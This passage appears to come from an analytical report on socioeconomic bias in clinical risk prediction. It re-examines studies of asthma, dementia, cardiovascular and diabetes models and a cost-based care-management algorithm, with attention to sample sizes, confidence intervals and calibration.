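Both ratings measure resources, so using them as stand-ins for access assumes that people with fewer resources have more trouble getting care. Some evidence for this comes from the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, where 68% of families in the lowest HOUSES quarter had access to the online patient portal, compared with 92% in the highest. Results of an asthma questionnaire were on file for 99% of children whose families had portal access and 77% of the other children. Children in cheaper homes may therefore have less complete records, though a portal is a much smaller part of access than being able to see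 a doctor.

Each measure misclassifies some people. HOUSES does not count residents, so a family of seven can get the same score as a retired couple next door. Area measures give everyone in an area the same score, and in earlier comparisons they put 20% to 35% of people in the wrong socioeconomic group.

### Fifteen children with asthma

*Assessing socioeconomic bias in machine learning algorithms in health care* (Juhn et al., 2022) used HOUSES to check two models that predict whether a child with persistent asthma will have an attack within a year. The models came from a trial at a Mayo pediatric practice. One was a Naïve Bayes classifier, which treats each input as separate evidence and combines the results. Its five inputs were previous attacks, symptoms, hospital visits for asthma, and two types of medication. The other was a gradient boosting machine, which combines many small decision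 trees. It used more inputs, including race and the HOUSES quarter.

The counts below follow from the published rates for the children in the test data.

| | Poorest quarter (15 children) | Other children (92) |
|---|---|---|
| Naïve Bayes: attacks predicted | 3 of 8 | 17 of 29 |
| Naïve Bayes: false alarms | 3 of 7 | 23 of 63 |
| Naïve Bayes: balanced error rate | 53% | 39% |
| Gradient boosting: attacks predicted | 4 of 8 | 22 of 29 |
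| Gradient boosting: false alarms | 4 of 7 | 39 of 63 |
| Gradient boosting: balanced error rate | 54% | 43% |

The balanced error rate was 1.35 times as high for the poorest quarter of children with Naïve Bayes and 1.25 times as high with gradient boosting. Both models did slightly worse than chance for the poorest children. Most of the gap came from missed attacks rather than false alarms.

Juhn and colleagues chose the balanced error rate because no single fairness measure has general support and a model can't satisfy every measure. They wanted to count both false positives and false negatives, and they weighted the two equally because the right weights depend on how a clinic uses the model. The balanced error rate also suits these data better than plain accuracy, since 53% of the poorest children had an attack, compared with 32% of the others.

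The researchers treated a ratio below 0.8 or above 1.25 as a meaningful difference, the same limits that Davoudi and colleagues used for surgical pain. The rule comes from AI Fairness 360, an open-source program for checking models, and 1.25 is 1 divided by 0.8. It does not adjust for sample size, and its result can change when researchers compare accuracy instead of error. For gradient boosting, the ratio of error rates is right at the limit, but the ratio of balanced accuracies is 0.81, within the range.

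With so few children, one prediction can change the result. If Naïve Bayes had predicted one more attack among the poorest children, 4 of 8 instead of 3, the ratio would have fallen from 1.35 to 1.19 and passed the test. The gap of 14 percentage points has a 95% interval of very roughly −13 to 41, by the standard error formula given earlier. Juhn and colleagues call the study exploratory and its findings preliminary. They also describe the gap by HOUSES as larger than those by age, sex and race, but their results contradict this. The ratio was 1.75 for boys against girls with Naïve Bayes, and 1.57 for younger against older children with gradient boosting.

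The evidence that poorer children had less complete records is stronger. Asthma severity was missing for 41% of the poorest quarter and 24% of the others in the training data, and for 53% and 25% in the test data. Across both sets, it was missing for 17 of the 37 poorest children and 47 of the 194 others, a difference of 22 percentage points with an interval of about 5 to 39. Razzano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, repeats the 41% as the share of children with missing records, but these children had records that lacked asthma severity.

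It is less clear that the missing entries caused the errors. Severity was not among the five inputs of the Naïve Bayes model, so missing severity entries could not have directly affected its predictions, though they may indicate that other entries were missing too. But in the training data, the poorest children were about as likely as the others to have a routine checkup on record (86% and 88%), which suggests that the groups differed more in what clinicians wrote down than in whether the children came. Rates of undiagnosed asthma were also similar, at 4 of the 34 poorest children and 11 of the 112 others.

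The national area index placed only 6 children in the test data in the most deprived quarter, and none of them had an attack, so sensitivity and the balanced error rate could not be computed for this group. The plain accuracy of Naïve Bayes was 0.95 times as high for these 6 children as for the rest, which is well within the limits, but the ratio was 0.75 when children were grouped by HOUSES.

### Dementia models under three ratings

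*Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models* (Liu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) made the same kind of comparison with far more patients. The researchers predicted dementia one year ahead from age, sex, five years of diagnosis codes and a flag for each year without a visit. They trained four types of model separately on two sets of people from the same Minnesota county. The smaller set had 3,041 participants in the Mayo Clinic Study of Aging, 679 of whom developed dementia. The larger had 19,572 people from a records system covering the county, including 7,335 cases.

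The two sets differ in how cases were identified. The aging study examined its participants, and a committee made the diagnoses, so someone who rarely saw a doctor could still be recorded as a case. In the larger set, a case needed a dementia code from ordinary care. A gap in the aging study is therefore harder to attribute to wrongly recorded outcomes. Liu and colleagues expect missed diagnoses in the larger set to inflate false negatives among poorer people, but an undiagnosed patient whom the model flags counts as a false positive.

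The table gives balanced error rates for the random forest, which averages many decision trees and had the lowest overall error rates. The 95% intervals are in parentheses.

| Data and rating | Men, higher status | Men, lower status | Women, higher status | Women, lower status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aging study, HOUSES | 27% (22–32) | 38% (26–49) | 33% (26–39) | 28% (18–38) |
| Aging study, national area index | 28% (23–33) | 54% (17–88) | 32% (26–37) | 24% (10–42) |
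| Aging study, state area index | 25% (20–31) | 40% (29–50) | 31% (24–37) | 32% (23–42) |
| County records, national area index | 26% (24–27) | 30% (21–39) | 26% (24–28) | 26% (20–33) |
| County records, state area index | 25% (23–27) | 28% (24–32) | 23% (21–26) | 26% (23–29) |

Poorer men had higher error rates in every row, but poorer women had them in only some. With men and women combined, the HOUSES gap in the aging study was small (32% against 29%). For women, the choice of rating could also reverse the direction of the gap. With logistic regression, women of lower status had a slightly lower error rate than other women when rated by HOUSES (36% against 38%), but a much higher one when rated by the national area index (46% against 37%).

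For most comparisons in the aging study, the intervals are too wide to establish even the direction of the difference. Across all four models, the clearest gap was for men grouped by HOUSES with Naïve Bayes. The error rate was 57% (50–63) for lower status and 39% (33–44) for higher status. The state-index gap for men in the table may also be real, since its two intervals imply a difference of roughly 2 to 26 points.

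Liu and colleagues nevertheless label nearly every difference statistically significant, including one between 34.2% and 34.6%, probably because they ran t tests on the results of 1,000 bootstrap samples, drawn by repeatedly resampling the same test patients. Testing this way makes chance differences look certain, as with repeated data splits.

The paper also converts a HOUSES gap of 6.9 points in the balanced error rate into 69 more misclassified patients per 1,000. That conversion is correct only if half the patients have dementia. Where dementia is rarer, the number of additional misclassified patients depends mostly on false alarms.

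The data give little support to thin records as the main cause. People in the aging study averaged more than 80 visits over the five years. Those in the lowest HOUSES quarter had 0.17 years without a visit, compared with 0.12 for the others. By the state index, people of lower status had slightly fewer years without a visit (0.11 against 0.14), yet this index produced the largest random forest gap for men and women combined (36% against 28%). However, counting years without a visit doesn't show how thin the record is for a year with only one visit, and Liu and colleagues left out anyone with no record in the whole period.

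The ratings disagree because they group different people together. Of the 652 participants in the lowest HOUSES quarter, only 78 (12%) were also in the lowest group by the national index, and 261 (40%) by the state index. The overlap with the national index is small partly because the county is well-off by national standards. Only 129 participants fell in that index's most deprived quarter, so the overlap could not have exceeded 20%. Of those 129, 60% were also in the lowest HOUSES quarter, but the group excluded most of the people in cheap homes.

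### Rebalancing for one group and not another

Liu and colleagues suspected that the models did worse for poorer people partly because the training data contained few of them. They added artificial patients to the training data until the lower-status and higher-status groups were the same size. The method, called SMOTE-NC, creates each artificial patient by blending a real one with similar patients. They kept the ratio of cases to non-cases unchanged and tested the new models only on real people.

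The gap shrank when the researchers balanced and tested with the same rating. In the aging study, the random forest's balanced error rate was initially 8% higher, in relative terms, for the lowest HOUSES quarter than for the others. Balancing on HOUSES reduced this difference to 2% but widened the gap by the national area index from 8% to 25%. (The article's text gives 30%, but its table gives 25%.) Balancing on the state index reversed the national gap, leaving people in the most deprived national group with an error rate 30% lower than everyone else's.

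The same thing happened in the county records. Balancing on the state index cut the state-index gap for logistic regression from 4.5% to 0.2% but widened the national-index gap from 5.6% to 9.3%. In both examples, a hospital that rebalanced its data by one rating and checked only that rating would conclude that the rebalancing had worked.

The most dramatic figures depend on very few people. The most deprived national group in the aging study had 35 cases, so about 10 would have been in the test data. Missing one more of them would raise the group's balanced error rate by about 5 points, enough to account for nearly the whole increase from 8% to 25%. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the changes in the gaps were statistically significant. The results justify checking more than one rating after any correction, but they do not show that rebalancing on HOUSES harms people in deprived areas.

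Rebalancing also can't fill in missing entries, since an artificial patient made from two thin records has a thin record too.

### Heart disease risk by neighborhood: ranking

Studies of cardiovascular risk equations are much larger. These equations predict heart attacks, strokes and related events from a few factors such as age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking, and doctors use them to decide who should take preventive drugs. Researchers usually report a concordance index, a form of AUC for events that happen at different times. It is the probability that, of two patients, the one who has an event sooner has the higher risk score.

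Dalton and colleagues (2017), in *Accuracy of Cardiovascular Risk Prediction Varies by Neighborhood Socioeconomic Position*, tested the Pooled Cohort Equations, which were then the standard American formula, on 109,793 Cleveland Clinic patients followed for up to five years after a cholesterol test. The concordance index was 0.70 (95% interval 0.67 to 0.74) for patients from disadvantaged neighborhoods and 0.80 (0.78 to 0.81) for those from the most affluent ones. This gap is far too large to be due to chance, unlike the gaps in the asthma study and most of those in the dementia study.

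The American Heart Association's newer PREVENT equations, published in 2023, may rank patients by risk more evenly across groups. Their developers built them with data on about 3.3 million adults and tested them on another 3.3 million, according to MDCalc, a website for medical calculators. In *Performance of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk in Electronic Health Record–Based Clinical Practice*, Hong, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested the equations at Duke University's health system on 127,151 patients with complete data and 406,230 with some data missing. They found that discrimination was strong and consistent across demographic and socioeconomic groups. No study tested both formulas on both populations, so the improvement over the Cleveland result may come from the equations, the patients or the place.

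### Heart disease risk by neighborhood: calibration

There is more consistent evidence that the equations understate risk in deprived areas. Dalton and colleagues found that the equations systematically underpredicted risk for patients from disadvantaged neighborhoods. A neighborhood disadvantage index alone accounted for 32% of the variation in event rates between census tracts, while the equations' predictions accounted for 10%. Patients with the same age, blood pressure and cholesterol apparently had different risks depending on where they lived, a problem that complete records of those inputs would not solve.

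*Socioeconomic Deprivation* (2022), a study of 15,506 people, found the same direction of error in two scores without any measure of deprivation, even after recalibration. ASSIGN, a Scottish score that includes deprivation, had a smaller error. It predicted a risk of 8.4% for the most deprived people, of whom 9.1% had an event, and the difference was not statistically significant.

At Duke, PREVENT modestly underestimated risk overall, and more so in the larger set that included patients with missing data. According to *Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations* (Harris, Bilker and Hennessy, 2026), its calibration ratio (predicted risk divided by observed risk) was well below 1 in the most disadvantaged neighborhoods. In the same study, PREVENT ranked patients by risk about equally well across groups, so the two measures lead to different conclusions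 about whether it works as well in those neighborhoods.

Harris and colleagues argue that part of this calibration gap comes from how researchers count events. The Duke study used the Kaplan–Meier method, which treats someone who dies of another cause like someone who leaves the study and could still have a heart attack later. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people in a deprived area die early of other causes, and 80 of the remaining 800 have a cardiovascular event. The true share is 8%, but Kaplan–Meier gives 80/800, or 10%. A model that correctly predicted 8% would appear to understate risk by a fifth. In a richer area where only 50 of 1,000 people died early and 95 of the other 950 had an event, the estimate would again be 10%, but the true share would be 9.5%, so the distortion would be much smaller.

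This weakens the Duke result, but how much of the gap it explains is unknown, because nobody has recalculated the gap with other deaths counted properly. Harris and colleagues also hypothesize that PREVENT itself errs by combining all other causes of death, from cancer to overdose, into one category. The direction of any such error is uncertain. If more people died of other causes than the model predicts, fewer would be left to have heart attacks, and the model would overstate their risk.

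### Adding deprivation to the equations

*Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility* notes that Britain's QRISK calculator has included a measure of area deprivation since 2007. PREVENT includes one as an optional input, the Social Deprivation Index, which doctors look up by zip code. Razavi and colleagues report that adding any one of PREVENT's optional inputs raised the concordance index by at most 0.004.

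Deprivation can still matter when the gain is this small. In the earlier example of groups A and B, correcting B's scores would also raise the pooled AUC by only 0.004, but the clinic would find many more of B's cases. *Cardiovascular Risk Associated With Social Determinants of Health* (Xia, An and colleagues, 2024) similarly found that, in 26,316 participants from four American studies, adding area-level social factors to the older equations left discrimination unchanged but modestly improved calibration.

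Other tests found little benefit of either kind. *Toward a Deeper Understanding of PREVENT for 10 Year Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Risk* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) retrained PREVENT with and without social factors on the records of American adults, and the changes were small and inconsistent. *PREVENT Equations in Young Adults* (Gauen, Petito and colleagues, 2026) applied the published version with the deprivation index to 161,202 people in their thirties in Southern California. Including the index did not improve performance or fairness between racial and ethnic groups. The base equations predicted only 54% of the risk observed among Black participants but were close to correct for the other groups. The study compared racial and ethnic groups rather than neighborhoods, so the index could have improved predictions for deprived areas without this comparison showing it.

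A correction that works in one place may also be wrong in another. The American College of Cardiology's *How Well Does the PREVENT Model Predict 10-Year ASCVD Risk* (2025) summarizes a test in four health systems. PREVENT underestimated the event rate in three of them and was close in the fourth. The underestimate was larger for women at some hospitals and for men at others. A health system therefore needs its own calibration figures for deprived neighborhoods.

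Even those figures would leave out many people with poor access, because the equations need a cholesterol result and several other measurements. Gauen and colleagues started with 1,066,388 members aged 20 to 39 who had no history of cardiovascular disease. They excluded 798,623 (three-quarters) because at least one input was missing or outside the range the equations accept, even though everyone belonged to a health plan and the study allowed cholesterol results up to six years old.

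## A comparison by patients' reported trouble getting care

Grouping patients by insurance or address puts many of them in the wrong access group. Zink and colleagues instead grouped All of Us participants by their own answers about cost and delays, in a study released as a preprint in December 2024 and later published in *Nature Health* as *Access to care affects electronic health record reliability and AI-driven disease prediction* (2026). According to the preprint, their diabetes model had a similar AUC in every access group but found a smaller share of cases among patients who had delayed care or had trouble affording it. Groups A and B in the earlier example differed in the same way. In the diabetes study, however, the difference amounts to about 12 patients and could be due to chance.

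### The access groups

The study covers 134,513 participants who answered the access survey and had linked records. Those who reported no delays and no trouble affording care in the past year form the standard-care group. Anyone who reported a problem with cost went into the cost-constrained group, and anyone who reported a delay went into the delayed-care group.

| | Standard care | Cost-constrained | Delayed care |
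|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 62,454 | 57,654 | 46,582 |
| Average age | 59.4 | 51.2 | 47.3 |
| Women | 58% | 69% | 71% |
| Participants in the diabetes sample | 23,705 | 22,822 | 18,626 |
| Average age in the diabetes sample | 58.3 | 49.9 | 45.4 |
| New diabetes on record within two years | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

About 32,000 people, or 69% of everyone who delayed care, are also in the cost-constrained group, so similar results in the two groups are largely the same result counted twice.

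More than half of the participants (53.6%) had "low access" by these definitions, which include some fairly mild problems. For example, taking a cheaper prescription to save money counted as a cost problem, although anyone who did so had presumably seen a doctor to get it. If only the people who go years without care have much sparser records, averaging them with the rest of the low-access group makes the gap look smaller than it is for them.

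The survey also covers only the past 12 months, whereas the model's inputs come from the previous two years and its outcomes from the following two. Someone who delayed care during a few months without insurance may have had normal access for most of those four years.

### Conditions missing from the records

Zink and colleagues compared participants' answers about 37 conditions with the diagnosis codes in their records. For each condition, they calculated, of the people who said they had it, the share with no record of it. This share was significantly higher among low-access participants for 29 of the 37 conditions. For hypertension, it was 47% in the low-access group and 41% in the standard-care group. For depression, it was 64% and 60%.

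Low-access participants were missing an average of 2.0 diagnoses, compared with 1.7 for standard-care participants. Part of that difference arises because low-access participants reported more illness. After adjustment for age, they had higher rates of 14 of the 15 most common conditions.

The records were incomplete for everybody, and access accounts for only a small part of what was missing. In the earlier blood pressure example, the clinic could find only the 44% of cases who had high blood pressure and had it on record. With 41% of those diagnoses missing, it would find 26% of all cases, and with 47% missing, 23%, a difference of three points. The diabetes model has many more inputs, so its gap could be larger, but a six-point difference in one missing diagnosis would not by itself produce a nine-point gap in sensitivity.

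The researchers also fitted a regression across all 37 conditions and found that low access reduced the chance of a recorded diagnosis by 1 percentage point, or 2 points when they looked only at the past year. These figures probably understate the effect on sick people, because the regression estimates a single effect for participants who report a condition and those who don't, and most participants don't have most of the conditions.

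Age could account for some of the difference in missing diagnoses, since older people tend to have longer records and the standard-care group is 8 to 12 years older on average. The comparison did not adjust for age.

Alternatively, the diagnosis may be on record at a different clinic. All of Us usually gets a participant's records from the health care organization that enrolled them. Yang, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Investigation into EHR data coverage in the All of Us Research Program*, compared these records with insurance claims for 246,128 participants from 2011 to 2021. Of all the diagnoses, procedures and drugs in the two sources, 59.4% fell in months when only one source showed any activity for that patient. After adjustment for other characteristics, people with lower incomes and people on Medicaid had more care recorded in the claims relative to the All of Us records.

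A poorer patient's missing hypertension diagnosis may therefore mean that several clinics share the patient's care. The model lacks the diagnosis whether the patient gets care elsewhere or gets none, but linking records between clinics would fill it in only in the first case. Claims can't show how common the second case is. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, uninsured participants had relatively more of their care in the All of Us records, probably because they generated few claims.

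### Whether patients or records are right

Zink and colleagues treated patients' reports as correct, so every reported condition without a code counted as an error in the record. Crull, O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Concordance Between Survey and Electronic Health Record Data*, instead treated the record as correct for medical conditions in a COVID-19 study of 34,908 people. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two sources agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.71 for diabetes and 0.66 for hypertension but only 0.26 for anemia. Patients are probably a fairly good source for the conditions that matter most to a diabetes model and a poor source for some of the other 37.

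Patients also leave out conditions that their doctors have recorded. *Discordance Between Electronic Health Records and Self-Reported Data* (Mojtahedi, Bolourian and colleagues, 2026) found that about a quarter of All of Us participants with colorectal cancer on record did not report having had it. The share was 39% for traumatic brain injury, and it was higher among people without a college degree. People on Medicaid more often reported a condition that their record lacked.

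If patients with poor access are less likely to know their diagnoses, some of their conditions will appear in neither the survey nor their records. The comparison can't count those conditions, so it would understate how much is missing from the records.

### Lower sensitivity at a similar AUC

The diabetes sample had 52,046 participants, over 60% fewer than the full sample. The main reason may be that the records ended in July 2022, so participants who joined late did not have two years of follow-up. The sample also excluded people who already had type 2 diabetes on record, but that alone can't explain such a large drop.

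The overall AUC was 0.754 (95% interval 0.726 to 0.783). It was lower in both low-access groups than in the standard-care group, but not significantly so. At the Youden threshold, the model found 66.4% of cases in the standard-care group, 58.2% in the cost-constrained group and 57.0% in the delayed-care group. The largest sensitivity gap was therefore 9.4 percentage points, while the gap in balanced accuracy was 3.6 points. Since balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, the difference in specificity follows:

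3.6 = (9.4 − gain in specificity) / 2, so gain in specificity = 2.2 points

The model missed more cases in the delayed-care group and raised slightly fewer false alarms. Lower scores for everyone in the group would have both effects, as in group B of the earlier example. To see whether lower scores could be the whole explanation, suppose that scores follow normal curves with equal spread, as in that example, and that the AUC in the standard-care group is 0.754. A sensitivity of 66.4% then goes with a specificity of about 71%. Lowering every score by a quarter of a standard deviation would reduce sensitivity to 57.0%, raise specificity by about 8 points, and lower balanced accuracy by less than 1 point.

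The reported figures don't match this. Specificity was only 2.2 points higher in the delayed-care group, so the model must also have been worse at separating cases from non-cases there. An AUC of about 0.71 in that group would fit the figures, with cases scoring about a quarter of a standard deviation lower than in the standard-care group and non-cases less than a tenth lower. Missing diagnoses could produce this pattern, because people who are about to develop diabetes tend to have more related conditions, and so more diagnoses that can be missing from their records.

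The gain in specificity is more reliable than the drop in sensitivity because each group has more than 18,000 non-cases. A uniform drop in scores just large enough to produce that gain would lower sensitivity by only about 2.4 points. The remaining 7 points of the sensitivity gap are estimated from a small number of cases.

Age may have lowered the scores too. The delayed-care group is 13 years younger on average than the standard-care group, and a diabetes model that includes age will usually give younger people lower risks. But according to patients' records, a slightly larger share of the delayed-care group developed diabetes, so the model probably understates their risk. The preprint contains no calibration results that could confirm this, and it doesn't compare patients of the same age.

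### About 12 patients

The preprint's intervals for each group's sensitivity are very narrow, extending at most 0.7 points on either side, while its interval for the overall AUC extends nearly 3. The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of cases, and the sample had few. For the table, that number is estimated by multiplying each group's size by its event rate, then used in the standard error formula given earlier. The results are approximate because the preprint rounds its event rates to one decimal place.

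| | Standard care | Cost-constrained | Delayed care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate number of cases | 142 | 160 | 130 |
| Sensitivity | 66.4% | 58.2% | 57.0% |
| Interval in the preprint | 65.9% to 67.0% | 57.6% to 58.9% | 56.3% to 57.7% |
| Interval based on the number of cases | 59% to 74% | 51% to 66% | 49% to 65% |

The 9.4-point gap in sensitivity between standard and delayed care then has an interval from about −2 to 21 points. If there were no true difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 11% of the time. The model found roughly 74 of the 130 cases in the delayed-care group, and would have found 86 at the standard-care group's sensitivity.

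An interval as narrow as the one in the preprint would require about 19,000 cases in the delayed-care group, which has only 18,626 patients. The calculation probably used the number of patients in each group instead of the number of cases. Using patients gives a margin of 0.6 to 0.7 points on either side, which almost exactly matches the published intervals. The preprint says only that the intervals come from the central limit theorem, so readers can't confirm this explanation from the text.

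With intervals based on the number of cases, neither the gap in sensitivity nor the gap in AUC is statistically significant. The preprint's main finding, a significant gap in sensitivity but not in AUC, looks like an example of a problem that doesn't show up in AUC. It arises because the sensitivity intervals are more than ten times too narrow, while the overall AUC interval is about as wide as one would expect from some 310 cases. An AUC gap of 0.04, the size that would fit the sensitivity figures, would have an interval of about 0.07 on either side, so it would not be significant either.

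Combining the two low-access groups would help only a little. Together they contain 28,341 people and roughly 200 cases. If the model's sensitivity for them were about 58%, the gap would be 8 points, with an interval extending about 10 points on either side.

A gap of 9 points is still the best single estimate from these data, and it is large enough to matter to a clinic. With about 200 cases in each group, the confidence interval for an observed gap of 9.4 points would just exclude zero. A study would need about 415 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size. All of Us may now have enough participants for such a study, since many more people had completed the access survey in the later data that Abegaz and colleagues used.

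### Giving the model an access indicator

Zink and colleagues tried two ways of closing the gap. One was to add an indicator of standard care, an input that is 1 for people in the standard-care group and 0 for everyone else. This didn't change the AUC, but balanced accuracy and sensitivity rose slightly for the delayed-care group. In their preprint, they describe the rise as significant.

A group indicator can sometimes improve predictions much more. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) predicted colorectal cancer over ten years in 77,836 Black and white adults from the southeastern United States. A family history of the disease normally raises a person's risk, but Black participants' answers about family history seemed less reliable. They were less likely than white participants to report a family history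 (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely to say they didn't know (7.2% against 4.4%), even though they developed the cancer slightly more often.

A model without race had to give family history the same weight for everyone, and it multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.26. The second model included an indicator for Black participants and an interaction, an extra input that is 1 only for Black participants who reported a family history:

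log odds = (other inputs) + a × family history + b × Black + c × (family history × Black)

In this model, a reported family history multiplied the odds by 1.80 for white participants and by 1.02 for Black participants. Among people who reported no family history, Black participants had 1.38 times the odds of white participants. Having no recorded family history was therefore less reassuring for Black participants, which the model could now account for.

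The AUC rose only slightly, from 0.608 to 0.611 for Black participants and from 0.612 to 0.613 for white participants. But the share of Black participants in the higher-risk half of the test data rose from 66.1% to 74.4%, and the predicted risks became better calibrated for both groups.

The race indicator may also have reflected differences in screening, access to care or environment. When the researchers added education, household income and insurance to the model, family history still predicted cancer better for white participants. They warn that such adjustments can fail when the model overfits or the recorded outcome is biased. Their outcome data came from cancer registries, death records and a follow-up survey, so the study did not depend on one clinic having recorded the diagnosis.

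The diabetes study had a less suitable setup, since its preprint describes a group indicator but no interactions. An indicator alone shifts the log odds of everyone in a group by the same amount, which can correct scores that are uniformly too low. It can't give a blank for high blood pressure less weight in one group than in another. Even an interaction would not identify which patients with a blank have high blood pressure.

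The indicator's small effect is still surprising. After adjustment for age, 11.4% of the delayed-care group said they already had type 2 diabetes, compared with 7.7% of the standard-care group. If new diabetes followed the same pattern, patients in the delayed-care group would have about 1.5 times the odds of developing it as patients of the same age in the standard-care group, and the indicator should have raised their scores. Obesity and blood sugar may already have accounted for the extra risk, or LASSO may have given the indicator little weight. Doctors may also have missed enough cases in the delayed-care group to make its risk look normal, in which case the model's correction for delayed care would be wrong.

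### Asking patients about their conditions

The other remedy was to add the conditions that participants reported in the survey. Sensitivity in the cost-constrained group rose from 58.2% to 69.4%, and the gaps between the access groups shrank greatly or disappeared. The AUC rose in both low-access groups, but not significantly. Zink and colleagues take these results as evidence that missing and noisy data caused part of the original gap.

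The improvement is less likely than the original gap to be due to chance, because both versions of the model scored the same patients. The rise in sensitivity is equivalent to detecting about 18 more cases out of 160. If the new version detected 30 cases that the old one missed, but missed 12 that the old one detected, the rise would be statistically significant. It would remain significant unless the two versions differed on more than about 84 cases in total.

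The cause of the improvement is much less certain, because the self-reported conditions appear to include diabetes itself. The model used all of these conditions, according to the preprint, whose lists contain both type 2 diabetes and prediabetes. Zink and colleagues excluded people whose records showed type 2 diabetes, but they do not mention excluding people who said they had it.

A man might have been diagnosed with diabetes years ago at a clinic outside All of Us. If his All of Us record doesn't mention the diagnosis, the study will count him as not having diabetes, even though he reports the disease in the survey. When a participating clinic enters the diagnosis a year later, the study will count him as a new case. A model that uses his survey answer will give him a high score, but only because he had already reported the disease.

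There could be many people like him. In the COVID-19 study by Crull and colleagues, 2.6% of participants without diabetes in their records said they had it. The same share of the diabetes sample would be about 1,350 people. If just under a quarter of them received a diagnosis code within two years, they would account for all of the roughly 310 recorded cases. The COVID-19 study used different clinics and did not separate types of diabetes, so this estimate shows only that the problem could be large.

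Old diagnoses that reach the record late would also affect the original comparison. They are probably more common among patients who delay care or divide it between clinics, and a model trained to predict new disease may detect them poorly. Late recording could therefore explain some of the sensitivity gap. The researchers could check both results by excluding everyone who reported diabetes at the start and running the models again.

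Adding the other conditions could still be useful. A patient who reports high blood pressure gives the clinic information that its records may lack, and a short questionnaire costs little. But a patient who never comes in may never receive the questionnaire, and Zink and colleagues acknowledge that most clinics don't collect such answers in a form a model can use. They suggest looking for signs of poor access in data clinics already have, such as doctors' notes and the pattern of past visits.

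### Unverified outcomes and missing participants

The study could not check whether participants without a diabetes diagnosis were free of the disease. As in the earlier example of missed diagnoses, the true gap could be larger or smaller than the measured one. If the delayed-care group had 30 undiagnosed cases and the standard-care group had none, the gap would be about 14 points if the model flagged 10 of the 30, and between 4 and 5 points if it flagged 25.

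People with the worst access are also likely to be missing from the study. Those who answer the optional access survey differ from those who skip it. Yadav, Chaibub Neto and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Term Engagement of Diverse Study Cohorts in Decentralized Research*, found that 38% of enrolled participants had completed the survey by the September 2021 data release. White participants made up 54% of those enrolled but 75% of those who answered. Black participants made up 21% of the first group and 9% of the second, and people with household incomes under $50,000 made up 42% and 31%.

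In *Increasing Representativeness in the All of Us Cohort Using Inverse Probability Weighting*, Kambara, Sharma and colleagues (2025) compared the data release that the diabetes study used with a national health survey. All of Us participants were older, more educated and more likely to have insurance than the general population, but they rated their health as worse. Kambara and colleagues calculated weights that count underrepresented groups more heavily. These weights bring ten characteristics, including insurance, much closer to national figures, but trouble getting care is not one of the ten. The weights also don't correct for differences between participants who answered the access survey and those who didn't.

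Most of the linked records come from health care organizations that enrolled the participants, so the study mainly compares people who already had some contact with a clinic. Someone who has not seen a doctor in five years is unlikely to have enrolled this way. A model would have almost no data on such a person, so the 57% sensitivity for the delayed-care group may be a poor estimate of how often it would detect their diabetes.

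## An algorithm in use that predicted spending instead of illness

The diabetes model predicts a recorded diagnosis of the disease the clinic wants to find. Some risk models instead predict a substitute that is easier to measure than the outcome that matters. In the best-known case, American health systems chose patients for extra care using a commercial algorithm that predicted how much each patient would cost. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, but that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

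### Sicker patients at the same score

The program, called care management, gives patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Health systems and insurers apply algorithms of this type to roughly 200 million Americans a year, by industry estimates. At the academic hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for enrollment. For patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked their primary care doctors to consider enrolling them.

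The sample consisted of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. All had insurance, 71% through commercial plans and 29% through Medicare. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. A count of conditions can miss undiagnosed illnesses, so the researchers also compared clinical measurements. At equal scores, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher.

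Obermeyer and colleagues simulated how correcting the difference would change who was selected for the program. They replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The simulation used patients' actual numbers of conditions, which a model can only predict. It also replaced white patients only with Black patients, so sick white patients below the cutoff stayed out. The 46.5% figure is a good indication of how unequal the ranking was, but Black patients would probably make up a smaller share of those selected by a real replacement model.

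### How a good cost prediction misleads

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs, to predict total spending in the next year. It did not use race. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 the next year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The algorithm was well calibrated for spending in both groups.

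But at the same level of spending, Black patients were sicker than White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients. Black patients had less surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis.

A simplified example shows how this misleads a clinic. Suppose access groups A and B have 1,000 patients each, and full treatment costs $3,000 a year per chronic condition. Patients in A get all the care they need, while patients in B get two-thirds of what they need, so each of their conditions costs $2,000. Patients in B have one and a half times as many conditions as patients in A, so the two groups have the same spending. The clinic flags patients whom the model expects to cost $18,000.

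| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged among those who cost $18,000 | 80 of 100 (6 conditions each) | 80 of 100 (9 conditions each) |
| Flagged among those who cost $12,000 | 40 of 200 (4 conditions each) | 40 of 200 (6 conditions each) |
| Flagged among those who cost $6,000 | 20 of 700 (2 conditions each) | 20 of 700 (3 conditions each) |
| Balanced accuracy for costing $18,000 | 87% | 87% |
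| Sensitivity for having at least 6 conditions | 80% | 40% |
| Balanced accuracy for having at least 6 conditions | 87% | 69% |

If scores are distributed the same way across groups at each level of spending, every measure computed against recorded cost is equal across groups, including AUC, balanced accuracy, calibration, and even the cross-group AUCs that Kallus and Zhou proposed. The gap appears only when researchers evaluate the model against illness.

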